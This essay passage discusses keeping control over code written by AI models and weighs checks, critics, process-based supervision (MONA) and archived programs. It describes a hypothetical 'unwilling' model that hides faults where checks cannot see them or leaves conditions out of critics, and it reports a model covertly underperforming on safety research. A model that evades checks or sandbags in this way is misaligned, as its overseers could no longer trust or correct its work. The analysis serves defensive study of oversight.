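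However, such programs usually change over time. Vendetect's original function was safe because its inputs would never make it call itself more than a few times, but Claude's rewrite did not account for this. A person who changes an old program can make the same mistake if nobody recorded why the code was written that way. Years later, a company may understand each line of its invoice software without knowing which lines depend on one another.

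When a model writes *a new program for every request*, as in many database tools, it makes new choices each time, and many users cannot read the program. Control then depends mostly on rules in the executor and on critics like those of Kambhampati and colleagues, which people can check once and reuse. These can stop a query from deleting records or a plan from including an impossible action, but they cannot determine what a user means by a word such as "popular".

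OpenAI has described a program too large for anyone to survey. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team spent five months building a product without writing any code by hand. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the usual time, and the product has daily users inside the company. According to InfoQ (2026), it has roughly a million lines of code, and engineers used prompts and feedback to guide the agents that wrote it. At ten seconds per line, reading it all would take about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, and the agents would keep changing it during that time.

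Those who argue that control is restored can point out that nobody reads all of a large human-written system either. Engineers divide such systems into parts, test how the parts work together, and trace failures to particular lines. They can do the same with code written by a model, but not with a neural network of similar complexity. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's project, recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most instead of trying to remove them from the process.

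On the other side, OpenAI's model also wrote the product's tests, documentation and monitoring tools, so much of what the engineers know about the program comes from the same model that wrote it. Readable code can also be hard to predict when thousands of lines interact. A network trained for one purpose and tested thoroughly in the setting where it will work might be easier to predict than a million-line program, even though nobody can read the network's weights.

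### Careless and unwilling writers

The examples so far mostly involve *careless* writing, in which the mistakes are not aimed at gaps in the checks. An *unwilling* writer is a model that tends to do something other than what people asked while appearing to comply. The term describes this behaviour and does not imply that the model has feelings about the task.

Checks that work well against careless mistakes may work badly against an unwilling writer. If a program has *n* faults and the checks catch a share *c* of them, then

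faults that remain = *n*(1 − *c*)

If a writer makes 100 careless faults and checks catch 90% of them, about 10 remain. An unwilling writer that can predict the checks could choose only faults they miss, and all 100 would remain. People would normally measure the 90% catch rate on ordinary mistakes, so it is a poor guide to this case.

Some protections do not depend on the model's behaviour. A spending limit in the executor blocks a large payment whether the model proposed it by mistake or on purpose, and a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof from any source. The critics in LLM-Modulo offer similar protection, but an uncooperative model that helped describe the possible actions could deliberately leave out a condition. The critics also test whether a plan reaches its goal, not whether the goal is acceptable. Kambhampati and colleagues note that their proposal could do harm if the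 plans serve "malicious goals".

A model that resists a task can also do it poorly. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. Poor work may break no permission rule and pass every test. To notice it, people need some idea of how good the work could have been, which is hardest to judge on tasks they cannot do well themselves.

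Advocates of supervising the process try to prevent such behaviour during training. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that one version of the idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Developers reward each step according to whether a supervisor expects it to be useful, not according to what it later achieves. Training then gives the model no reward for a hidden plan that produces results many steps later. The method still depends on the supervisor's judgement, because the supervisor would also approve a harmful step that looks useful.

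Companies can also keep the programs a model writes. If reviewers later learn of a new way to hide faults, they can search the old programs for it, including those that passed every check at the time. Such a search would not find an alteration like Thompson's, which leaves no trace in the source code.
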